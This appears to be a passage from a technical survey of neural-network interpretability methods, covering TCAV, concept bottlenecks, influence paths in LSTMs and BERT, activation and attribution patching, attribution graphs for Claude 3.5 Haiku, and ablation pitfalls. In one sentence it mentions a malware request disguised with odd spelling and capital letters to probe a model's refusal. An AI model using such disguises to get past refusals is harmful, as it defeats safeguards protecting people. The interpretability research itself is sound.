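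Step 4 is sensitive to the arbitrary scale of each unit's activation. Suppose the classifier gives C and D equal weights of 1, so the derivative is 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying C by 10, as before, reduces its gradient to 0.2, and a classifier trained without a penalty on large weights would then give C a weight of 0.1. The derivative becomes 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. Subtracting the average activations of the two sets, as Karvonen and Marks did for race, avoids this problem because the entry for C grows tenfold as its gradient shrinks tenfold, leaving their product unchanged.

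Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. A network could recognise a cab from either the picture or the word "cab", so they used its accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed this accuracy closely. When 50 people looked at pixel maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

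This is good evidence that TCAV can work, but a picture and its caption are unusually easy to separate, especially when the examples of the caption concept have all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

### How stable the directions are

The random photographs make the results vary. An analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments with 10 to 300 random examples roughly confirmed this for models that use images, tables, text, or images and text together.

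The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to the way the score counts the signs of S(x). Suppose S(x) is very close to 0 for 20% of zebra photographs. A tiny change in v can reverse the sign of S(x) for these photographs, and the signs may all reverse together because they depend on the same v. The score could then be 0.6 with one random sample and 0.8 with the next, however large the samples are.

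Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the score over several runs with a modest number of random examples each. Averaging the derivatives themselves would also solve the problem. That average changes only slightly when v does, so its variance falls as 1/N too.

A stable direction can still give different results in different layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another, although linear classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images and 2.1% in a network trained on photographs.

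These results need not contradict one another, because each layer is a different cut through the network and a direction in one layer is a different factor from a direction in another. But an analyst who tests a single layer can't conclude that the whole network treats crosses as evidence for or against a class.

### A concept that the network represents but does not use

If a linear classifier detects a concept accurately, the network represents that concept. The directional derivative is meant to test whether the network also uses the concept, but it can give the wrong answer. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction,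 so the network was not relying on colour, yet colour received the highest possible TCAV score, 1.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused this. A toy network shows how it could happen. Unit V is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, unit G is 1 for green bars and 0 for red ones, and the score for "vertical" is simply V:

| | V | G |
|---|---|---|
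| Average activation for green bars | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average activation for red bars | 0.1 | 0 |
| Direction for "green" (the difference) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 |

The derivative along this direction is 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8 for every image, so "green" gets a TCAV score of 1. This happens because the direction for "green" is partly a direction for "vertical". A linear classifier could separate the colours using G alone, but the usual penalty on large weights favours using V as well.

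Averaging the derivatives would not help, because the average is also 0.8. Measuring the influence of the units first would help, since V has an influence of 1 and G has 0. But the analyst would still have to interpret V, and she might label it "green" if she looked only at the bars that activate it, because 90% of them are green. Starting with influence therefore moves the risk of confusing correlated concepts from the measurement to the interpretation. She could resolve the confusion by checking whether V responds to a green horizontal bar.

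Nicolson and colleagues found a similar problem when only triangles could be red in the training images. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. They think it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Recolouring the triangles would have given stronger evidence, because red was a sure sign of a triangle in these images and could have raised the score even where the network could classify the image correctly without it.

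### Concepts that always occur together

In another version of these images, all the triangles were red and no other shapes were. The directions for "red" and "triangle" were then almost identical, so analyzing them could not have shown which concept the network used.

An analyst who began with an influential unit would have the same difficulty. If she found that the unit responds to red triangles, she could not tell from the images whether it responds to the colour, the shape or the combination. She could test the network on a blue triangle, but its training data contained none, so its response might not show how it handles familiar images. The network may also represent both properties with a single factor, in which case "red triangle" would be a more accurate label than "red" or "triangle" alone.

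### Measuring the effect of a concept directly

The recolouring test doesn't require a direction at all. Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* as:

effect of concept C = average output with C added − average output with C removed

The analyst intervenes on the concept and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This is easy with coloured bars but difficult with photographs. If cars and bicycles often appear together, the analyst has to edit cars out of street scenes to find out whether they affect the "bicycle" score. Goyal and colleagues used an image-generating model to approximate such edits, but they warn that the model can learn the same correlation and add a car when generating a bicycle.

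People can edit text more easily. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping the rest the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Other workers gave every text a rating of one to five stars, and the researchers trained BERT to predict the ratings. These are the average changes when one aspect went from negative to positive:

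| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the four aspects in the same order as people did, but it reacted about 45% more strongly to service.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well several explanation methods could estimate the effect of each edit without access to the edited text. A simple baseline performed best overall. It looked for a real review with the desired combination of aspects and compared BERT's output for that review with its output for the original. The baseline beat TCAV, but the comparison was uneven because the baseline was given the intended change and TCAV was not. TCAV also measures the effect of a small step along a direction, which may be a poor guide to the effect of rewriting a sentence.

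Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, automated the editing. They specified how concepts such as gender, education and work experience affect one another, then had a language model write CVs, medical posts and interviews with nurses to match. To change a concept, they recalculated everything that depends on it and regenerated the text. As before, the best method they tested looked for a similar existing text, this time among the generated ones. It put the effects of two changes in the right order about 74% of the time.

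These effects differ from influence, which holds the other factors fixed. In the CV data, gender affects education and work experience, so changing a candidate's gender can also change their qualifications. A model that used only the qualifications would therefore show an effect of gender.

Toker and colleagues also report that the two general-purpose language models they tested were less sensitive to race, gender and age than models trained on the data. They suggest that the developers' later training reduced this sensitivity. However, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any of the other four models when predicting violence against nurses.

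### Building the concepts in

A *concept bottleneck model* has concepts built in from the start. Its first part, g, predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs. Its second part, f, uses only those concepts to predict the result, such as the severity of arthritis, so the output is f(g(x)). The natural place to cut the network is between the two parts, where each factor already has a name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models make about as many errors as ordinary networks.

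The names given to concepts can still be wrong. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced the concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

A factor can also contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose the factor for bone spurs is 0 for patients without spurs, 0.9 for older patients with spurs and 1 for younger ones. It predicts spurs perfectly, but f can also use it to estimate a patient's age. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a "minimal" version in which the concept must also predict the factor. The definition of proxy use similarly requires association in both directions.

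### Matching units to concepts

*Network dissection* uses concepts to label individual units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit in image networks matched each concept in a large collection of labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that single units were significantly more interpretable than would be expected from an arbitrary division of the layer's activations. This gives some support to explanations that treat units as factors.

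Dissection measures only association, so a unit that matches "wheel" might have no effect on the "sports car" score. But an analyst could rank the units by influence and then use dissection to interpret the top ones, as long as the collection includes the right concepts.

*Concept relevance propagation* combines the two approaches in a similar way. It traces shares of the network's output, called relevance, back through a chosen unit to units in earlier layers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) applies it to VGG16, using a photograph of a bee-eater, a bird. One group of units seemed to represent an animal on a branch. Most of the relevance traced back through this group went to earlier units that respond to feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures.

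An analyst who knows what the units are made from can test the label. For example, if these units also respond to a fur coat on a rail, the label "animal on a branch" is too specific. But relevance is a form of attribution, so it doesn't measure influence.

### Influential factors without a name

Ranking units by influence can find a factor that nobody has thought to collect examples of, which methods that start from a concept cannot do. But the explanation is incomplete until someone works out what the factor represents.

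Researchers can use sparse features to discover such factors, since the autoencoder learns the features without being given any concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that this is what sparse autoencoders are good for. According to the paper, they have disappointed on tasks where researchers already know the concept, such as making a language model discuss a particular subject, and succeeded on open questions, such as what makes people click on a headline.

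Discovered features are hard to verify when nobody knows what to expect, so *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether the features recover known concepts. The researchers trained autoencoders on an image model's activations without using the images' object labels, then looked for features that matched those labels. Even a basic sparse autoencoder recovered the objects better than older methods, although it was no better at rebuilding the activations. This is encouraging, but the test covers only concepts that people have already named and does not show whether any of the features influence a decision.

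*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) returns to using concepts that researchers choose in advance. It assigns the features to concepts before training, then uses the features to edit prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. The researchers don't need to interpret the features after training, but they can't discover concepts they didn't choose.

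## Influence along paths through a network

A ranked list of units shows which ones matter but not how information travels between them. Suppose a network has units A and B in one layer, units E and F in the next, and an output of E + F. E could copy A while F copies B, or E could copy B while F copies A. All four units have an influence of 1 in both cases, so the ranked lists are identical, even though A's information reaches the output through E in the first case and through F in the second.

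To tell the versions apart, an analyst can measure the influence of each *path*, a chain of connected factors from an input to the output. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient along a path is the product of the gradients of its steps, and an input's gradient is the sum over all its paths. Averaging over the cases gives:

influence of a path = average over cases of (gradient of step 1 × gradient of step 2 × …)

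In the small network from the earlier sections, f = 2C − D, x1 reaches the output through both units, while x2 reaches it only through C:

| x1 | x2 | x1 through C | x1 through D | x2 through C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Influence** | | **1.5** | **−0.5** | **1.5** |

The influences along the two paths from x1 add up to its total influence of 1.0. The total does not show that the influence through D is negative. Removing D would therefore raise x1's influence to 1.5.

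The analyst has to multiply the gradients along a path in each case before averaging across cases. Suppose a path has two steps, each with a gradient of 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, but the two are never 1 in the same case. Multiplying the averages would give 0.25, but a small change never passes through both steps, so the path's influence is 0.

### Subject-verb agreement in an LSTM

Members of the Carnegie Mellon group first applied this idea to language. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied how a network chooses between "run" and "runs" after a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree". An *LSTM* is a recurrent network with a memory that it carries from word to word. At each word it computes new content for the memory, and *gates* control how much new content to add, how much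 old content to keep and how much to pass on.

The quantity of interest was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Averaging the lists of numbers that represent "boy" and "boys" gave a neutral noun, neither singular nor plural. This noun served as the baseline for integrated gradients, to isolate grammatical number. Because the method was integrated gradients, the results are attributions and satisfy completeness.

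There were 16 paths through the gates when nothing came between the subject and the verb. A prepositional phrase raised the number to 6,946, and an adverb raised it to 41,561. In every type of sentence, the same path had the largest average share of the positive attribution. It runs through the first layer into the second layer's memory, stays there until the verb, and then goes to the output.

This path carried 33% to 47% of the positive attribution in the shortest sentences, but only 3% to 10% in the longer ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the other paths' contribution is insignificant by comparison. Their figures don't support this for the longer sentences, where the other paths together carried at least 90% of the positive attribution. For plural subjects, this path carried more than a randomly chosen path in only 91% to 93% of comparisons, so in some sentences many other paths must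 have carried more than it did.

They then split the part of the path through the second layer's memory into its 650 neurons. Two of these consistently carried the most attribution. Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two in the same network by switching neurons off, which is good evidence that they matter.

A noun between the subject and the verb, such as "tree", affected the verb through a similar path. If it differed from the subject in number, it pushed the network towards the wrong verb. Lu and colleagues tested the paths by fixing some of the network's internal values at their averages and measuring how often it still preferred the correct verb:

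| Part left working | Sentences with a prepositional phrase | Sentences with a phrase and an adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the network clearly needs something on the subject's path. But the experiment blocked the path by fixing the new content computed at the subject, which also blocks every other path that starts there, so the result doesn't show that the network needs this particular path. Keeping only this path preserved about half of the accuracy above chance, or slightly less, so the claim that it is sufficient seems too strong.

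Blocking the other noun's path helped most when the two nouns differed in number. For singular subjects followed by a prepositional phrase with a plural noun, accuracy rose from 74% to 94%.

### Patterns in BERT

Listing every path isn't practical in BERT because a sentence of just over ten words has at least 100 billion of them. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word. *Attention heads* bring in information from other words, and a *skip connection* copies the word's own numbers to the next layer.

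*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* therefore groups paths into *patterns*. A pattern fixes some of the points that a path passes through and leaves the rest open, and its influence is the total for all the paths that fit. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a pattern that fixes only an input word and the output, so that it includes all the word's paths.
2. For each word position in the first layer, calculate the influence of the paths that pass through it. Add the position with the most influence to the pattern.
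3. Do the same for each later layer, keeping the earlier choices.
4. Between each pair of chosen positions, pick the most influential attention head or skip connection. This leaves a single path.

If the word counts against the correct answer, the search looks for the most negative influence instead.

The search can miss the best path because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose two paths through one position each have an influence of 3, and the only path through another position has an influence of 5. The search would choose the first position because its total is 6, and end with a path whose influence is only 3. The paper acknowledges that the search doesn't guarantee the best result.

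The researchers tested the patterns on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, two kinds of agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun, and the classification of short texts as positive or negative. They kept the positions on the patterns of words that favoured the correct answer and set everything else to zero. For comparison, they kept the same number of positions chosen in other ways. These are the accuracies averaged over the seven tests:

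| Positions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 92% |
| Influence patterns | 98% |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 89% |
| Highest influence in each layer | 59% |
| Largest attention weights | 57% |
| Random | 55% |

The patterns did far better than a list of the most influential positions in each layer, but their lead over conductance was much smaller. This suggests that much of the advantage came from using a better measure than influence for this purpose. A reduced model that outperforms the original is not a faithful copy of it. The reduced model probably did better because the researchers used the correct answers to choose what to keep, and so removed parts that had caused errors.

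Patterns that also fixed the attention head or skip connection at each step averaged only 72%. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in these patterns, although each step offered just one skip connection and 8 or 12 attention heads. Much of the influence on the answer therefore went through copying, which attention weights alone don't show.

The patterns also suggested that BERT sometimes gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In one set of sentences with a singular subject, the model chose the correct verb 100% of the time if another clause contained "love" and 99% if it contained "hate", but only 82% if it contained "like". "Love" and "hate" influenced the choice much as a singular noun would, which happened to favor the correct verb. The researchers describe findings of this kind as speculative.

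### Activation patching

Researchers who study large language models often measure a component's effect by changing its activation. *Activation patching* takes the new activation from a second prompt:

1. Run the model on a *clean* prompt, such as "The boys behind the tree", and record the quantity of interest.
2. Run it on a *reference* prompt, such as "The boy behind the tree", and save the activations.
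3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its saved value and let the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the quantity of interest in step 1 from the new one.

The analyst copies a component's internal value for one applicant into the model's computation for another, much like copying an entry from one application into another. The result measures the replacement's total effect on the output, along all paths that start at that component.

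Activation patching requires a separate run for every component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation:

estimated effect = (reference activation − clean activation) × gradient of the quantity of interest at the clean activation

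The gradient is the influence of the component on a single case. Multiplying it by the change in activation gives an attribution whose baseline is the reference activation. The sign is reversed because the patch moves the activation towards the baseline. Kramár and colleagues credit the method to Neel Nanda, a co-author, and the underlying approximation also to two earlier papers by other researchers.

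The estimate is exact if the output responds in a straight line to the component. In the small network, this is true of C but not of c, the weighted sum that C's ReLU receives:

| Clean input | Reference input | Component | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | C | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | c | −3 | −4 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | C | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | c | 3 | 0 |

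In the last row, c starts where the ReLU is flat, so its gradient is 0 and attribution patching misses it completely.

### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues found that saturation of this kind is common in attention. An attention head compares a *query* from the current word with a *key* from each word it can attend to, then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. In a typical example, patching the query lowers one word's match score, relative to the alternatives, from 6 to −2. The word's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient-based estimate of that change is only −0.02, because the gradient is tiny when the weight is close to its maximum.

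The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

AtP\* also deals with cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel out. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would make it −0.99 and the total 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values. If the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate for that layer includes only the direct effect of 1.00.

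This can overstate the importance of a component whose effects really cancel out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to make a shortlist and checking it with activation patching. To check for missed components, they patch random groups of components left off the shortlist. In their tests, attribution patching beat all the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further.

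Another remedy, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the line from the clean activation to the reference activation. In the last row of the table, c rises from −0.5 to 1.5. Its gradient is 0 for the first quarter of that line and 2 after that, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying by the change in c, which is 2, gives the exact effect of 3. By completeness, this works for any component that the analyst moves alone, and it corrects errors from both saturation and cancellation. But it takes several runs per component, so it is slower than ordinary patching. Moving a whole layer at once is much faster, but then only the layer's total is sure to be right.

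*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Patching those four exactly would remove most of the error, if the analyst could identify them in advance.

### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Researchers use these scores to find *circuits*, parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023, consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. These heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to" with "Ann".

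*MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares circuit-finding methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of prompts. Each method proposes circuits of several sizes or ranks the components by importance. The benchmark measures how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It then takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method can't score well just by choosing a convenient size.

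Attribution methods and *mask optimisation*, which learns which components to keep, did better than the other approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and leaving out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. This suggests that noise is a substantial part of the error in the individual scores.

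The rankings depend on what the benchmark substitutes for the removed components. Miller and colleagues had earlier found that seemingly minor changes to this procedure can greatly change measures of a circuit's faithfulness.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or a neuron may do several unrelated things, so a path through it can be hard to interpret even if the path's influence is clear. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead traced paths through sparse features. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and a small research model with 18 layers.

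They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict what the model's neurons will output. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the features for the neurons produces a *replacement model*. For the research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

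To explain a model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original's run, keep them fixed, and add error terms equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. The replacement may still compute the output differently from the original.

An *attribution graph* shows the steps of this computation. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each edge is:

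edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the gradient of t's input with respect to s, with the attention weights and other non-linear parts held fixed. An edge is therefore an attribution with a baseline of 0, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Ameisen and colleagues say the core of this construction is essentially the same as in earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues.

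A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they remove the least important. They replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the importance of a node is the total strength of its paths to the output. If A is the table of scaled edges, one calculation covers paths of every length:

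A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the importance. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

They call this importance "influence", but it differs from influence as Leino and colleagues define it. In the small network at (1, 1), the edges into the output are 3 from C and −0.5 from D, which become 6/7 and 1/7. C receives equal edges from x1 and x2 (leaving out its constant term), while D receives one only from x1. The importance of x1 is therefore 6/7 × 1/2 + 1/7 = 4/7, and that of x2 is 3/7. But the gradient is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. The ranking is reversed because D's negative effect counts towards x1's importance. Counting it makes sense for deciding what to keep in a graph, since an opposing path is still part of the computation, but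 the result doesn't measure how the output would respond to a change.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

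The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped similar features. In the graph, the "Dallas" group raised the "Texas" group, which combined with a group for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path also led from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both paths.

The researchers tested this by changing the features' activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects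 the answer, because the replacement should not produce California's capital in a model that relies only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The same approach revealed parallel paths in arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one path computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers.

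### What the interventions can confirm

Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues fix the neurons' outputs up to a chosen layer and leave the attention weights unchanged. Within those layers, the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph, because both calculations use the same weights. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

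The interventions are also large. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers commonly set them to a negative multiple of their original activation. In the methods paper, they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a path exists, but the results are weaker evidence of how much the path normally contributes.

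Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests on the research model. Over 20 prompts, the importance of one feature to another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first on the second. They also made the same changes in the original model and the replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions in the two models, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. The agreement got considerably worse over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

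The length of a path also depends on the transcoder. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other, which may be part of how the original model works.

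### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention weights removes the explanation of why the model attended to one word and not another. In one example, the model was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the letter B next to the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want to know.

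The error terms can also hide the computation. When a prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Inactive features also don't appear by default, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. An explanation of why it answered would need to include those suppressed features.

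Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces the graphs for popular open models, so other researchers can now look for further examples.

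Attribution graphs address the same two questions as influence-directed explanations, but interpreting the factors still takes much more human work than finding them. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in circuit research, where finding components is increasingly automatic but explaining them still largely requires human analysis. It proposes a benchmark for language models that try to explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together.

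## Testing whether the named factor drives the decision

An explanation has *faithfulness* to the degree that it names what actually produced the behaviour. An analyst who says that a particular factor drove a decision may be making up to three claims:

- *Necessity*: the behaviour changes if she removes the factor.
- *Sufficiency*: the behaviour stays the same if she keeps only that factor.
- *Meaning*: the factor represents what she says it does.

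Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a lender's network has a unit P, which is 1 if an applicant's payslips show an income above $30,000, and a unit T, which is 1 if her tax return does. The score is P + T, capped at 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores 1. For an applicant whose documents both show a high income:

| Units left working | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| P and T | 1 | approve |
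| P only | 1 | approve |
| T only | 1 | approve |
| Neither | 0 | refuse |

Either unit is sufficient for the approval, so neither is necessary. The gradient is also 0 for both, because P + T is 2 and a small change leaves the score at its cap. An analyst who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither drives the approval. By contrast, in the model that approves only people who are old and have a high income, each input is necessary for an approved person but not sufficient.

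These tests also don't show what T means. T might respond to any tax return, whatever the income, and the analyst would have to try one with a low income to find out.

### What to put in place of the factor

An *ablation* removes a unit's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Researchers usually use zero, the unit's average output or its output on another input, and this choice can reverse the conclusion.

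Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. One neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and the score for "true" minus the score for "false" is the activation minus 2. The right answer therefore leads by 1 in both cases. The table shows its lead after different replacements:

| Replacement | Lead on a true statement | Lead on a false statement |
|---|---|---|
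| None | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Average (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a statement of the other kind | −1 | −1 |
| Value from a statement of the same kind | 1 | 1 |

On false statements alone, the model does better when the neuron is set to zero, so the neuron seems to push it away from the right answer. Replacing the neuron's value with its average correctly shows that the right answer's whole lead depends on the neuron. Replacing it with the value from another statement of the same kind makes the neuron look irrelevant.

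Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale:

dose = (new value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on a matched true and false statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Setting the neuron in the example to zero gives a dose of −2 on a true statement and 2 on a false one, which exaggerates the signal in both cases instead of removing it. An analyst who reports only that she "ablated" a neuron therefore hasn't said how much of its signal she removed.

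Zero has another side effect in language models, which rescale their final activations to a standard size before they compute word scores. If removing an attention head shrinks the activations, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains:

new score = r × (old score − head's contribution)

Here r is the old size divided by the new one. Suppose the correct word has a score of 12, of which the head contributed 0.5. If r is 1, the score falls by 0.5. If r is 1.02, it falls by 0.27, and if r is 1.05, it rises by 0.075, as if the head had been harmful.

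Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured r for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. They found that r was above 1 for all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, for 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and for 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend either not using zero as the replacement or holding the scale fixed.

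No replacement is neutral, however, since any of them can produce a combination of activations that no real input would.

### How later layers compensate

Later layers can also make up for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's *direct effect*, what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured the *total effect* on the same score.

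For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information and make the total effect at least as large. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. Late layers of neurons, which often lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that had contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute about 0.3.

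The paper also reports that, for layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect explains 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. This means the compensation was predictable, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the score it restored.

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head, and removal sometimes raised the score.

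Rescaling accounts for part of this. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also describe the figure as 30% of the compensation, which is a different quantity.

### Backups or counterweights

Removing a component can lower a score by less than the component added, even if no other component takes over its role. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a score and a later one that normally cancels 0.7x of it. Removing the earlier component also removes what the later one was responding to, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The name "Hydra effect" doesn't fit this case because it suggests that other heads take over from the one removed.

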